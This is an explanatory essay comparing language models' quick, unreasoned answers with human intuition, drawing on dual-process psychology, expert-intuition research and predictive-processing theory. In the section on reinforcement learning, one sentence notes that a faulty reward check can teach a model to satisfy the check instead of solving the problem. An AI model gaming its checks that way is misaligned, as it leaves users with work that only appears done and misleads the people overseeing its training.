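# Is a language model's next-token output like human intuition?

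## What is a next-token output, and who compares it to intuition?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The program is an artificial neural network, which puts an input through a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps determined by a very large set of adjustable numbers. For some years, AI researchers have compared what these networks do to human intuition, meaning a quick judgement that comes, without deliberate steps, from processes the person cannot observe.

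When asked for the capital of Illinois, many people first think of Chicago because it is by far the state's best-known city, but the capital is Springfield. Some people blurt out Chicago, and others catch themselves. A language model also answers without any visible work, and it too can give either city. People disagree about how much else the human and model responses have in common.

### From text to next token

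Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer adjusts the list at each position, using information from that position and the ones before it. By the last layer, the numbers at "is" in "The capital of Illinois is" reflect the whole phrase. The model then converts that final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

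Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token i with score z_i, in a vocabulary of n tokens:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score makes every value positive, and dividing each value by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose Springfield scores 3, Chicago 2 and Peoria 0, and that each city is a single token and the rest of the vocabulary can be ignored. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to about 28.5. The resulting probabilities, called the next-token distribution, are 0.71 for Springfield, 0.26 for Chicago and 0.04 for Peoria (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding).

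A separate step, called sampling, picks one token from the distribution. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Many systems instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a hundred draws here would yield Chicago about 26 times. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax.

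| Temperature | Springfield | Chicago | Peoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Temperature takes effect only after the model's layers have scored the candidate tokens, and it never changes their order. A model that answers "Chicago" once may still have given "Springfield" the highest score. This matters when comparing a model's mistakes with a person's.

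The chosen token is then added to the text, and the procedure repeats on the longer input. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, describe a film script with an AI assistant's reply torn out. A machine that predicts the next word could fill in the reply if someone repeatedly fed it the script and added the word it predicted. A reply of twenty tokens takes twenty forward passes. The ordinary loop never erases an earlier token, so if the model samples "Chicago", the next pass starts from "The capital of Illinois is Chicago", and later tokens can only add a correction.

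### Where the scores come from

Training sets the adjustable numbers that the network's scores depend on. In base training, developers run the network over existing text and compare its distribution at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that token received. In the Illinois example, the penalty would be 0.35 if the text continued with Springfield and 3.35 if it continued with Peoria. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university course notes, describes the approach as a statistical learning engine applied to trillions of words of human text.

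The result is a base model, which continues text in the same vein. Given a question about Illinois, it might answer or write more quiz questions. To address this, developers post-train the model on instructions, human preferences between answers, or answers that a program can check. This changes what the model tends to produce, but it still produces one token per forward pass.

Some post-training trains a model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. As Fortune (2025) explained, developers of "reasoning models" start from a pretrained model and use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error towards a goal, to make it output a series of logical steps that ends in a correct answer. Those steps are made of ordinary tokens, and each token joins the input for the next forward pass.

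A model's "output" is therefore ambiguous, and how plausible the comparison with intuition is depends on which meaning is intended. It might refer to the next-token distribution, which includes both Springfield and Chicago with different probabilities, but no answer has been selected yet. It might refer to a single token, but a token can be "the" or the first half of a surname, which is hardly a judgement. Or it might refer to a whole text, which can take thousands of forward passes and include drafts, checks and reversals, so producing it looks more like working on paper than having a hunch.

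The best candidate for comparison with intuition is an answer given without a chain of thought, as when a model is asked for the capital of Illinois and immediately answers "Springfield". Such an answer can be right or wrong, and it has no written intermediate steps. The category is not sharply defined, because even when a model writes a paragraph without a separate chain of thought, the early sentences become input for the later ones and may partly serve as one.

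### Who makes the comparison

The comparison draws on a contrast that is older than chatbots. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes two traditions in the field. The logic-inspired tradition saw sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence and tried to program it with hand-designed rules operating on symbols. The brain-inspired tradition, to which all three belong, saw the essence as learning representations from data. People in this second tradition might naturally use the word "intuition", because a trained network recognises a face without consulting any rule that a programmer wrote.

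Yoshua Bengio supplied the psychological terms for this comparison in 2019. Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). In the abstract of a keynote lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio wrote that progress so far had come mostly on perception and other System 1 tasks, which humans do "intuitively and unconsciously". A slide from the same month, in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), puts "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. It also lists System 1 as non-linguistic and System 2 as linguistic. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, fits awkwardly into this scheme because it was current deep learning but handled only language.

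GPT-2 prompted others to make the comparison in the opposite direction, from the model to the person. In *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, a forum post, Raemon (2020) asked, "Am I just GPT-2?" Most of his thinking seemed to him to consist of predicting, by crude association, the next thing he would say, and then saying it. One commenter saw a resemblance between GPT-2 and an experienced firefighter's intuition about what will happen next, but also pointed out differences. The firefighter has to choose an action as well as predict. When a fire behaves unexpectedly, the firefighter also notices and looks for the reason, whereas GPT-2, once trained, never compares its predictions with what happened. Another commenter objected to the whole method, because introspection may reveal how people rationalise their thinking more than how they think. This objection has force because Raemon was describing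 his own thought processes, which he could not observe if they are intuitive.

By late 2023, people were applying the System 1 label to language models in particular. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an introductory talk that the models of the day had only a System 1. He explained that people know the answer to 2 + 2 immediately but have to work out 17 × 24, and that a language model could not switch from the first mode to the second. It spent roughly the same time on each word, however hard the question was. He hoped for models that could take more time to give more accurate answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business used similar terms in its account of experiments by Michal Kosinski, Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi on ten generations of OpenAI models, saying that language models "move fast by default", which suggests System 1-type processing.

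The most quoted version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In his *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) said that the new form of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". He was speaking of AI that uses artificial neural networks and did not mention language models. He also did not explain what "modeling" covers, and a system can model the results of intuition without working the way intuition works. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remark to Hinton's Nobel lecture instead of his banquet speech, and its abstract applies the remark to large language models.

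OpenAI has used the word "intuition" in its product announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes two ways of improving models: unsupervised learning (here, more base training), which "increases world model accuracy and intuition", and training models to produce a chain of thought before they respond. The company also called GPT-4.5 its "last non-chain-of-thought model", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). A little over five months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented a system that switches between quick responses and longer reasoning. Karpathy's description, "only a System 1", was fair for 2023, but it now describes at most one way of running leading products.

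### The same machine under opposite labels

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, turns the usual labels around. He calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines". His reason is the loop. The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

A reply of T tokens therefore needs T successive forward passes, which Roitman counts as slow and sequential. He reserves the term "System 1" for models that go from an input to a structured decision in one pass or a few, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of five tools a program should call. He says these models take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model.

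Roitman and Karpathy agree about how the machine works, but Karpathy describes a single pass through the loop, which is a quick step of fixed size, while Roitman describes the whole loop, which is a long procedure. Both descriptions fit the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because the labels cover speed, effort, consciousness, language and sequential order, and writers choose the properties that suit their purpose. Bengio's slide stressed consciousness and language, while engineers tend to care about time. We therefore learn little from hearing a language model called "System 1" until we know which property the writer had in mind, which is a good reason to test the properties one at a time.

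### Metaphor, function, mechanism

People who make the comparison also differ in how much they claim. The weakest claim is a loose metaphor, which implies nothing about psychology. Roitman says his labels are a conceptual analogy for sorting AI systems by how they compute. Rosenbacke and his co-authors also call their System 1 talk metaphorical, but they write that language models function much like System 1 (fast, associative and fluent, with no mechanism for self-correction), and they conclude that human reason must govern the models as it governs human intuition. If the models need supervision because they lack self-correction, that conclusion depends on whether they actually lack it, which is a factual question that a metaphor cannot settle.

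A stronger claim is that a model's unreasoned answer serves the same function as a person's intuition, and succeeds and fails in similar ways. If so, the model's answers should be good on well-practiced tasks, wrong on the trick questions that fool people, and better when there is room for intermediate steps. Researchers can test these predictions by observing the model's behavior, without knowing how it works internally.

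The strongest claim is that next-token output and human intuition work alike internally. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, comes closest to making it. He notes that chatbots answering in one shot fall for many of the same cognitive illusions as people, and that they avoid many of them when they use a chain of thought. He takes this to suggest "a shared computational basis" for System 1 and System 2, which may be a single system that can run in one step or in many. The point holds for models, since the same network produces both kinds of answer. This shows that the brain could work the same way, but not that it does.

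Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of evidence that bear on that further step. Behavioural evidence covers what a model does when researchers treat it as a black box. Representational evidence concerns what information the model's internal activity encodes. Researchers usually check this by training a small classifier to predict a given fact from the numbers inside the model. Mechanistic evidence comes from changing those numbers and checking whether the answer changes. This last level matters because a network can encode information that it never uses.

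In the Illinois case, behavioural evidence would be a record of how often people and models say "Chicago". Matching rates would support a similarity in function but provide little evidence about mechanism, because a person may say "Chicago" because the name is familiar, while a model may say it because high-temperature sampling happened to select it. A classifier could show whether the network encodes Springfield when it produces "Chicago", and an intervention could show whether that encoding affects the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues regard evidence from interventions as the strongest but also scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's internal numbers, which confines most such work to small models and narrow tasks. They also warn against the opposite mistakes of reading human traits into fluent text and dismissing an ability because the machine arrives at it by an unfamiliar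 route.

Even a complete account of the model would not show that it shares a mechanism with the brain, because that claim also requires evidence about the brain. Experimenters cannot yet overwrite a person's thought of Chicago and see whether the person answers "Springfield".

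## What is human intuition, and does training a model resemble acquiring it?

In 1992, Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found AI research, defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a situation provides a cue, which gives an expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009) endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and trace it to research on chess. Grandmasters tend to spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider the best ones. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them.

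The Illinois question works the same way for someone who once learned the state capitals. The words "capital" and "Illinois" are the cue, and the person recalls Springfield without noticing any search.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied officers who command firefighters at fires. They found that the commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than narrowing their choice to two and comparing them, as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying out the option and acted on it if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and they moved on to another idea only when the flaw was hard to fix. The option comes from recognition, but imagining how it would play out is deliberate, so what people call a firefighter's intuition is often a quick proposal followed by a check. A language model that answers without a chain of thought has no written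 step that could serve as the check.

Experts often cannot explain what they recognise. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but who at first could not say how they knew. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

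Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, explains many quick judgements by simple rules. One is the recognition heuristic, which he studied with Daniel Goldstein. A person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the bigger one. Despite its name, this special-purpose rule of thumb differs from the recognition Simon had in mind. Someone who has never heard of Springfield might use a similar rule to guess Chicago.

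Daniel Kahneman traced many mistaken quick judgements to attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, when people are told that a student named Julie read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her grade average at graduation, most think of an average about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a weak guide to later grades. Similarly, people who think of Chicago when asked for the capital of Illinois may be answering the question "Which city in Illinois is best known?" Kahneman and Klein write that people have no inner marker to distinguish a correct intuition from one produced by a poor shortcut.

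### Two types of thinking, and the dispute over them

Dual-process theories group these quick judgements with other fast processes, such as recognising faces and carrying out practised habits. Stanovich introduced "System 1" and "System 2" as neutral labels in 1999, but Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, discourage both because the labels suggest two single systems in the brain, whereas the fast processes are varied. They prefer the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, and they separate the features that define each type from those that tend to accompany it.

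Evans and Stanovich define a Type 1 process as one that runs by itself once triggered and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A Type 2 process relies heavily on working memory and lets people reason about an imagined situation while keeping it separate from their beliefs about the real one. Type 1 processes supply a default response, and Type 2 processes may intervene. Speed, lack of awareness, association and bias are typical of Type 1 processes but do not define them. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that fast thinking must be Type 1, or that Type 1 thinking causes all errors.

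These definitions are hard to apply to a language model. A forward pass runs by itself once it has an input, but so does each of the thousands of passes that produce a long chain of thought. It is also unclear which part of a model, if any, corresponds to working memory.

Some of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones, such as "some vitamin tablets are not nutritional". In later experiments, people who were under time pressure or had to remember something else relied more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich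 argue that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed at random.

Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see no need to divide thinking into two types. They hold that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and that belief bias is a conflict between rules. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so rule-following does not settle whether there is one mechanism or two. By the same reasoning, exact arithmetic alone does not make a language model's forward pass deliberate.

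In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object to the lists of features themselves. They consider whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. A practised driver, for example, changes gear on purpose but with hardly any attention. They also find the features incoherent and want psychologists to drop the two-type scheme.

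Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that dual-process theory needs only one defining difference, and that the other features need not occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature unconnected to anything else predicts nothing. They also quoted passages in which their critics still described Type 1 processes as fast, autonomous and undemanding. The quotations show that it is hard to stop treating these features as a set, although in several of them the critics make only the weaker claim that the features "tend" to occur together.

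Even the weaker claim, that speed and bias tend to go together in people, is of little help in comparing human intuition with language models. Any such tendency may result from how human brains work, and a machine built differently need not share it. We therefore can't infer from a model's speed whether its answers will be biased or easy to correct.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) questions another common assumption, that intuition cannot produce certain correct answers. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. On the traditional view, people who answer correctly have deliberated and corrected their first thought.

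Researchers have tested this by asking for two answers to each problem. People give the first as fast as they can, usually with a deadline, something else to hold in memory, or both. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. Those who end up with the correct answer often gave it the first time. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting deliberation lowered average accuracy on classic bias problems only from 62% to 52%, so most of the correct answers didn't require much deliberation.

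De Neys admits that no experiment can rule out a little deliberation before the first answer, because dual-process theory sets no time limit on intuition. His evidence still weakens any simple link between speed and error. People who fall for a trick problem also tend to answer it more slowly and less confidently than a matched problem without the trick, although some studies have not found this. They may therefore have some sense of the right answer even when they give the wrong one.

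That finding may help explain how people notice their intuitive mistakes. A faint intuition of Springfield, competing with Chicago, could prompt a person to stop and think before any deliberation has begun. In the usual accounts, people start deliberating when they notice that the deliberate answer differs from the intuitive one, but they would already have to be deliberating to have that answer. De Neys regards this circularity as a basic fault in those accounts.

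If Melnikoff, Bargh and De Neys are even partly right, calling a model's output "System 1" may mean only that the answer came quickly.

### Seven properties to test

In a commentary on De Neys's article, Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers must test how far a process has the features of either system. (This is Samuel Klein, not the Gary Klein who studied firefighters.) The same approach suits language models. The table lists seven properties that people may have in mind when they compare a model's output to intuition.

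| Property | In a person | What to examine in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The answer comes within moments | How much computation precedes the answer |
| Automaticity | The answer comes without effort or a decision to think | Whether the computation runs the same way for easy and hard questions |
| Origin in experience | Past cases shaped the response | What the model learned from, and what training rewarded |
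| Opacity to its owner | The person cannot observe how the answer arose | Whether the model can report its own computation accurately |
| Felt conviction | The answer feels right, sometimes in the body | Whether anything in the model plays the part of that feeling |
| Characteristic errors | An easy or familiar answer displaces the right one | Whether the same questions produce the same mistakes |
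| Openness to override | The person can hold the answer back and replace it | Whether anything can replace a first answer before the model gives it |

Each row needs its own test because a system can match some rows and not others. A pocket calculator is fast and automatic and cannot report how it works, but it learned nothing from experience. A language model learned from a record of human experience, so origin in experience seems to be one of the stronger points of the comparison.

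### When experience produces good intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but the feeling did not go away. Klein, by contrast, had seen firefighters make good decisions under great pressure. After several years of work, the two men found that they mostly agreed.

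They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where reliable cues point to what will happen, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. With experience, firefighters can learn the signs that usually precede a burning building's collapse, and nurses can learn the early symptoms of illness in babies. Stock traders are worse off, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters face a similar problem. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

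A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players cannot know the next card, but they can learn which bets are reliably better than others.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if people are likely to develop wrong intuitions in it. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he had predicted, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

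Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment it concerns and by the person's opportunities to learn that environment, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Their test is easy to apply to a machine because it does not depend on whether the machine feels confident.

### What next-token training teaches

Text is a fairly regular environment, but some tokens are much easier to predict than others. "Springfield" is a likely continuation of "The capital of Illinois is", but many numbers could follow "The winning lottery number was". Base training also provides a lot of feedback, because every token in the text tests a prediction. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, or 36 million seconds. Even at one lesson per second, a player would need nearly 28,000 times that much practice to receive a trillion lessons, and developers train large models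 on trillions of words.

The amount of feedback a model gets in training does not make its learning humanlike. Kahneman and Klein note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples.

A model in ordinary base training also cannot make the typhoid doctor's mistake, because the text it predicts already exists and a wrong guess cannot change it. The danger can return if developers later train a model on text that models wrote.

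A bigger difference lies in the standard by which training marks each prediction. Base training rewards a model for matching what someone wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose that in a certain kind of text, such as unedited forum posts, "The capital of Illinois is" continues with Springfield 90% of the time and Chicago 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If the model gives Springfield a probability of q and Chicago the rest, its average penalty is:

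L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when q = 0.9. At q = 0.99 the model would give the right answer more probability, but the penalty would rise to about 0.47 because each writer who said Chicago would add more to it. Training therefore moves the model towards matching how often writers make the mistake as well as how often they give the right answer.

The surrounding text can change these frequencies. In an encyclopedia entry, Springfield will follow almost every time, so a good predictor should give it nearly all the probability. In a story about a pupil who failed geography, a good predictor should give Chicago more probability. Training a model only to continue text therefore rewards it for distinguishing truth from common error, but not for always giving the true answer the higher probability.

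Base training meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions well if the skill being learned is predicting text. If the skill is answering questions correctly, training meets them only where writers are mostly right or the context shows which writers are right. Where a popular mistake appears more often than the correct statement, the feedback is misleading, which makes the environment wicked in something like Hogarth's sense.

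People also learn from what others say and write. Most people who know the capital of Illinois read it or were told it by a teacher, and for facts of this kind, a model's training resembles part of a human education. The resemblance is weaker for Klein's firefighters, who act on a judgement and then see whether the building stands. A base model may learn from many descriptions of collapsing buildings, but its feedback still comes from the descriptions. Its output originates in experience, but much of that experience is other people's, and the model can learn from it only as far as they wrote it down.

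### What changes when training rewards correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checked answers changes the standard to correctness. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards success. A wrong answer such as Chicago gets no reward, however many people write it. This feedback brings training closer to the conditions under which a nurse or a chess player acquires skill.

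Reinforcement learning also gives less frequent feedback: a reply of several thousand tokens may receive a single reward, whereas base training corrects the model at every token. Developers can use the method only where they have a reliable check, and a faulty check can teach a model to satisfy the check instead of solving the problem. In reasoning models, the reward usually follows a long chain of thought, so the training may improve that written reasoning more than the immediate answer, which is the better candidate for an intuition.

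A reward for correctness alone has a further side effect, which Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, work out mathematically. Suppose that it rains on 70% of days with a certain kind of sky. A model that predicts rain with probability q, and receives one point for each correct prediction, earns on average:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The total keeps rising until q reaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though three days in ten are dry. Ding and colleagues show that subtracting the model's probability for the outcome it picked corrects this. The average push on q is then proportional to 0.7 − q, so it stops when q matches the real frequency of 0.7. Certainty does no harm when the answer is fixed, as with the capital of Illinois, but it does more damage in a medical forecast, where the patient needs to know the odds.

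Ding and colleagues set out to train what they call "machine intuition", and they cite Kahneman and Klein on the need for regularities and feedback. Their model, Bongard, reads a description of a situation and assigns probabilities to possible answers that the user supplies. It does not write text. The last stage of its training used 29 simulated environments, including games and business simulators. From a given position, the software tried every legal action and recorded how often each outcome followed, or calculated the exact odds. Training then adjusted the model towards those frequencies or odds with the same kind of logarithmic penalty that base training uses, but with simulated outcomes as the target instead of human-written text.

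During this stage, accuracy on a fixed set of questions from the same environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. Accuracy also rose on question sets the developers had kept out of the stage, in one case from 45.2% to 73.9% on 199 questions. The gains on these held-out sets may not come entirely from learning from outcomes, because the stage began with extra supervised training and a change in how the model reads questions. The company that built the model reported all these figures.

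Ding and colleagues also asked eight chat models to make fair random choices, 40 times each. Four answered "heads" on all 40 coin flips, while Bongard gave heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Bongard had an advantage because its earlier training included questions about random events, with the exact probabilities as targets. The chat models' answers are consistent with the idea that some training makes models too certain, but the test cannot show what caused them.

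Bongard is weak evidence about chatbots, because it picks from supplied options and was trained differently. It does show that a network can learn quick judgements from consequences as well as from text. Ding and colleagues have not yet directly tested how well Bongard judges consequences in environments it never trained in. Human experts often make mistakes when they apply their judgement outside the conditions in which they learned it. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse with signs of fraud.

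## How do predictive theories of the brain support the comparison?

Base training improves a language model by correcting its predictions, and many neuroscientists believe that brains learn in a similar way. According to their theory, called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. If they are right, a hunch and a next-token output may come from the same kind of learning.

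The idea goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist. In 1867 he described perception as the result of mostly unconscious mental activity that works like an inference from an effect on the senses to its cause. In *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger explain that the brain would need to infer causes because one sensory effect can have many. For example, a dark speck in the sky could be a bird nearby or an aeroplane far away. The brain cannot determine the cause from the speck alone, but it can guess a cause, predict what the eyes should receive if the guess is right, and revise the guess when the input differs.

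Friston and Parr (2026) write in *The phantastic organ* that Helmholtz's view of perception as inference now dominates neuroscience. Friston developed much of the modern theory, so this is a proponent's assessment.

### How an error corrects an estimate

Suppose that someone walking home at dusk expects a gate to be 10 metres ahead, but the input from their eyes suggests 14. The prediction error is 4 metres. On the theory, the brain moves its estimate part of the way towards the input:

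new estimate = old estimate + weight × (input − prediction)

The estimate moves from 10 to 11 with a weight of 0.25, and to 13 with a weight of 0.75. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* gives the simplest form of the same rule, in which the change in the estimate equals a learning rate times the error.

The weight depends on precision, which is how reliable the brain expects a signal to be. Mathematically, precision is 1 divided by the variance, a measure of how widely a signal's values spread. In the simplest case, where both the prediction and the input have bell-shaped uncertainty, the best weight is:

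weight = precision of input / (precision of input + precision of prediction)

In fog, the walker's eyes are less reliable than memory. If the input has a variance of 3 and the prediction a variance of 1, their precisions are 1/3 and 1, so the input gets a weight of 0.25. On a clear evening on an unfamiliar road, the variances might be reversed, giving the input a weight of 0.75. In both cases the new estimate lies between the prediction and the input, which *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* describes as a general feature of this kind of inference.

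Theorists think that the brain makes predictions at many levels at once. Higher regions send predictions down to lower ones, which send errors back up. Some levels track fast, fine detail, while others track slower changes. In these theories, attention may consist of adjusting precision, so that someone waiting for a phone call gives more weight to faint sounds.

Errors also change the internal model behind the predictions, but more slowly. A child who expects a teacher to say that the capital of Illinois is Chicago, and hears "Springfield", corrects the estimate of what the teacher is saying within a moment. If this happens often enough, the child comes to expect "Springfield".

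### The matching quantity in a language model

Wiese and Metzinger define surprisal, the technical measure of surprise in these theories, as the negative logarithm of an event's probability. A language model's training penalty is therefore the surprisal of the actual next token. A brain could not calculate the surprisal of its input directly, because it lacks the necessary probabilities. Friston therefore proposes that it minimises free energy, which it can calculate from its own model and which is never smaller than the surprisal.

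The walker's 4-metre error and the model's penalty look like different kinds of thing, but they are closely related. If a prediction has a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and variance v, the surprisal of an input x is:

surprisal = (x − m)² / (2v) + ½ ln(2πv)

The first term is the squared error multiplied by half the precision, so the same error adds more to the surprisal when the prediction was more confident. For example, an error of 4 gives a surprisal of 3.61 for a fairly confident prediction with a variance of 4, and 2.81 for a vaguer one with a variance of 16.

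The model's training also produces errors in the ordinary sense of outcome minus prediction. For each token in the vocabulary, the outcome is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it did not. Subtracting the predicted probability gives the direction and size of the push on that token's score. In the Illinois example, the errors are:

| Token | Predicted probability | Error if the text has "Springfield" | Error if the text has "Chicago" |
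|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield | 0.71 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| Chicago | 0.26 | −0.26 | +0.74 |
| Peoria | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

A procedure called backpropagation carries these errors back through the layers and works out how each adjustable number should change.

The resemblance isn't complete. Ordinary base training doesn't give less weight to unreliable text, as the walker does to their eyes in fog. Once developers have chosen the text, a token from a careless forum post counts as much as one from an encyclopedia. Also, in predictive coding, the most common proposal for how neurons might carry out the theory, each part of the network corrects itself using errors from its neighbours, while backpropagation works out changes across the whole network. Ofner, Ratul and colleagues (2021) describe a correspondence between learning in predictive coding networks and backpropagation, and a less studied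 link between precision weighting and natural gradient descent, a training method that accounts for how much each change would alter the network's predictions. These results connect two ways of training artificial networks, but don't show which, if either, the brain uses.

### Alexander's argument about levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses predictive processing to answer people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. He thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does when it thinks.

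Alexander argues that the genome cannot contain everything a person needs to know, such as their mother's face or the vocabulary of their language, so evolution produced brains that learn. He takes predictive coding to be the most powerful of the brain's learning methods. AI companies likewise could not write down everything a model should know, and their most powerful solution was next-token prediction. He compares the companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of its next sensory input.

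He then argues that the process that shaped a brain need not appear in its thoughts. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but people do not think about reproduction when they do arithmetic, and a monk can use an evolved brain to choose celibacy. Prediction may work the same way. Children learn addition partly because it predicts the word a teacher will say after "three plus three is". When they later add two numbers, they carry the one without thinking about what a teacher would say.

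Alexander sees no reason to describe language models differently from brains. Training rewards whatever internal mechanism predicts well, which can be much more than a record of which token tends to follow which. He cites interpretability research that found Claude uses geometric operations on an internal count of characters to place line breaks. He concludes that prediction describes how brains and models came to be the way they are, not what they do when they think.

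This is a good answer to the word "just". If a training goal fixed the limits of what a system could do, evolution's goal would limit people too. But Alexander was not trying to show that a model's output resembles intuition, and an argument for that conclusion needs more steps:

1. The brain learns mainly by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error.
2. A language model learns mainly by predicting tokens and reducing the error.
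3. Systems that learn from the same kind of error come to work in similar ways.
4. Human intuitions are quick products of what the brain has learned in this way.
5. A model's quick outputs are therefore like human intuitions.

Predictive theories of the brain may be wrong. Language models do learn by predicting the next token during base training, although post-training adds other kinds of feedback.

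Predictive processing supports the comparison mainly by offering a mechanism for how experience produces human intuitions. Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition explains where an expert's answer is stored, but does little to explain how experience put it there. In one of Alexander's examples, a person facing a tiger senses where it will pounce. That judgement draws on learned facts about tigers and a rough grasp of how bodies move, but the person is aware only of the result. If years of corrected predictions can build a model that produces such judgements, it is less mysterious that a person or a machine can answer at once without visible steps.

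The claim that similar learning leads to similar workings is the weakest, and Alexander's own analogy counts against it. Selection for reproduction produced both oak trees and people, so it doesn't determine what an organism is like inside. By the same reasoning, training for prediction doesn't determine how a system reaches its answers. Alexander writes only that a model's workings "probably" look like a world-model, an internal representation of how things are and behave. He also expects some differences in the algorithms, depending on what each system had to predict. Researchers have to examine brains and models directly to find out how large those differences are.

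### Errors after training

Unlike a brain, a deployed language model does not usually keep learning from its errors. Its parameters stay fixed during a conversation, however badly it predicts what the user writes next. A commenter on Raemon's forum post made the same objection about GPT-2.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a conversation still changes the model's predictions. If a user writes "No, I meant the biggest city", those words are added to the input, and the next distribution shifts towards Chicago. In the theory's terms, the estimate changes while the internal model stays the same. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes this in-context learning as a minimal version of the feedback that living things receive. It is minimal partly because nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the software saves the text and supplies it again.

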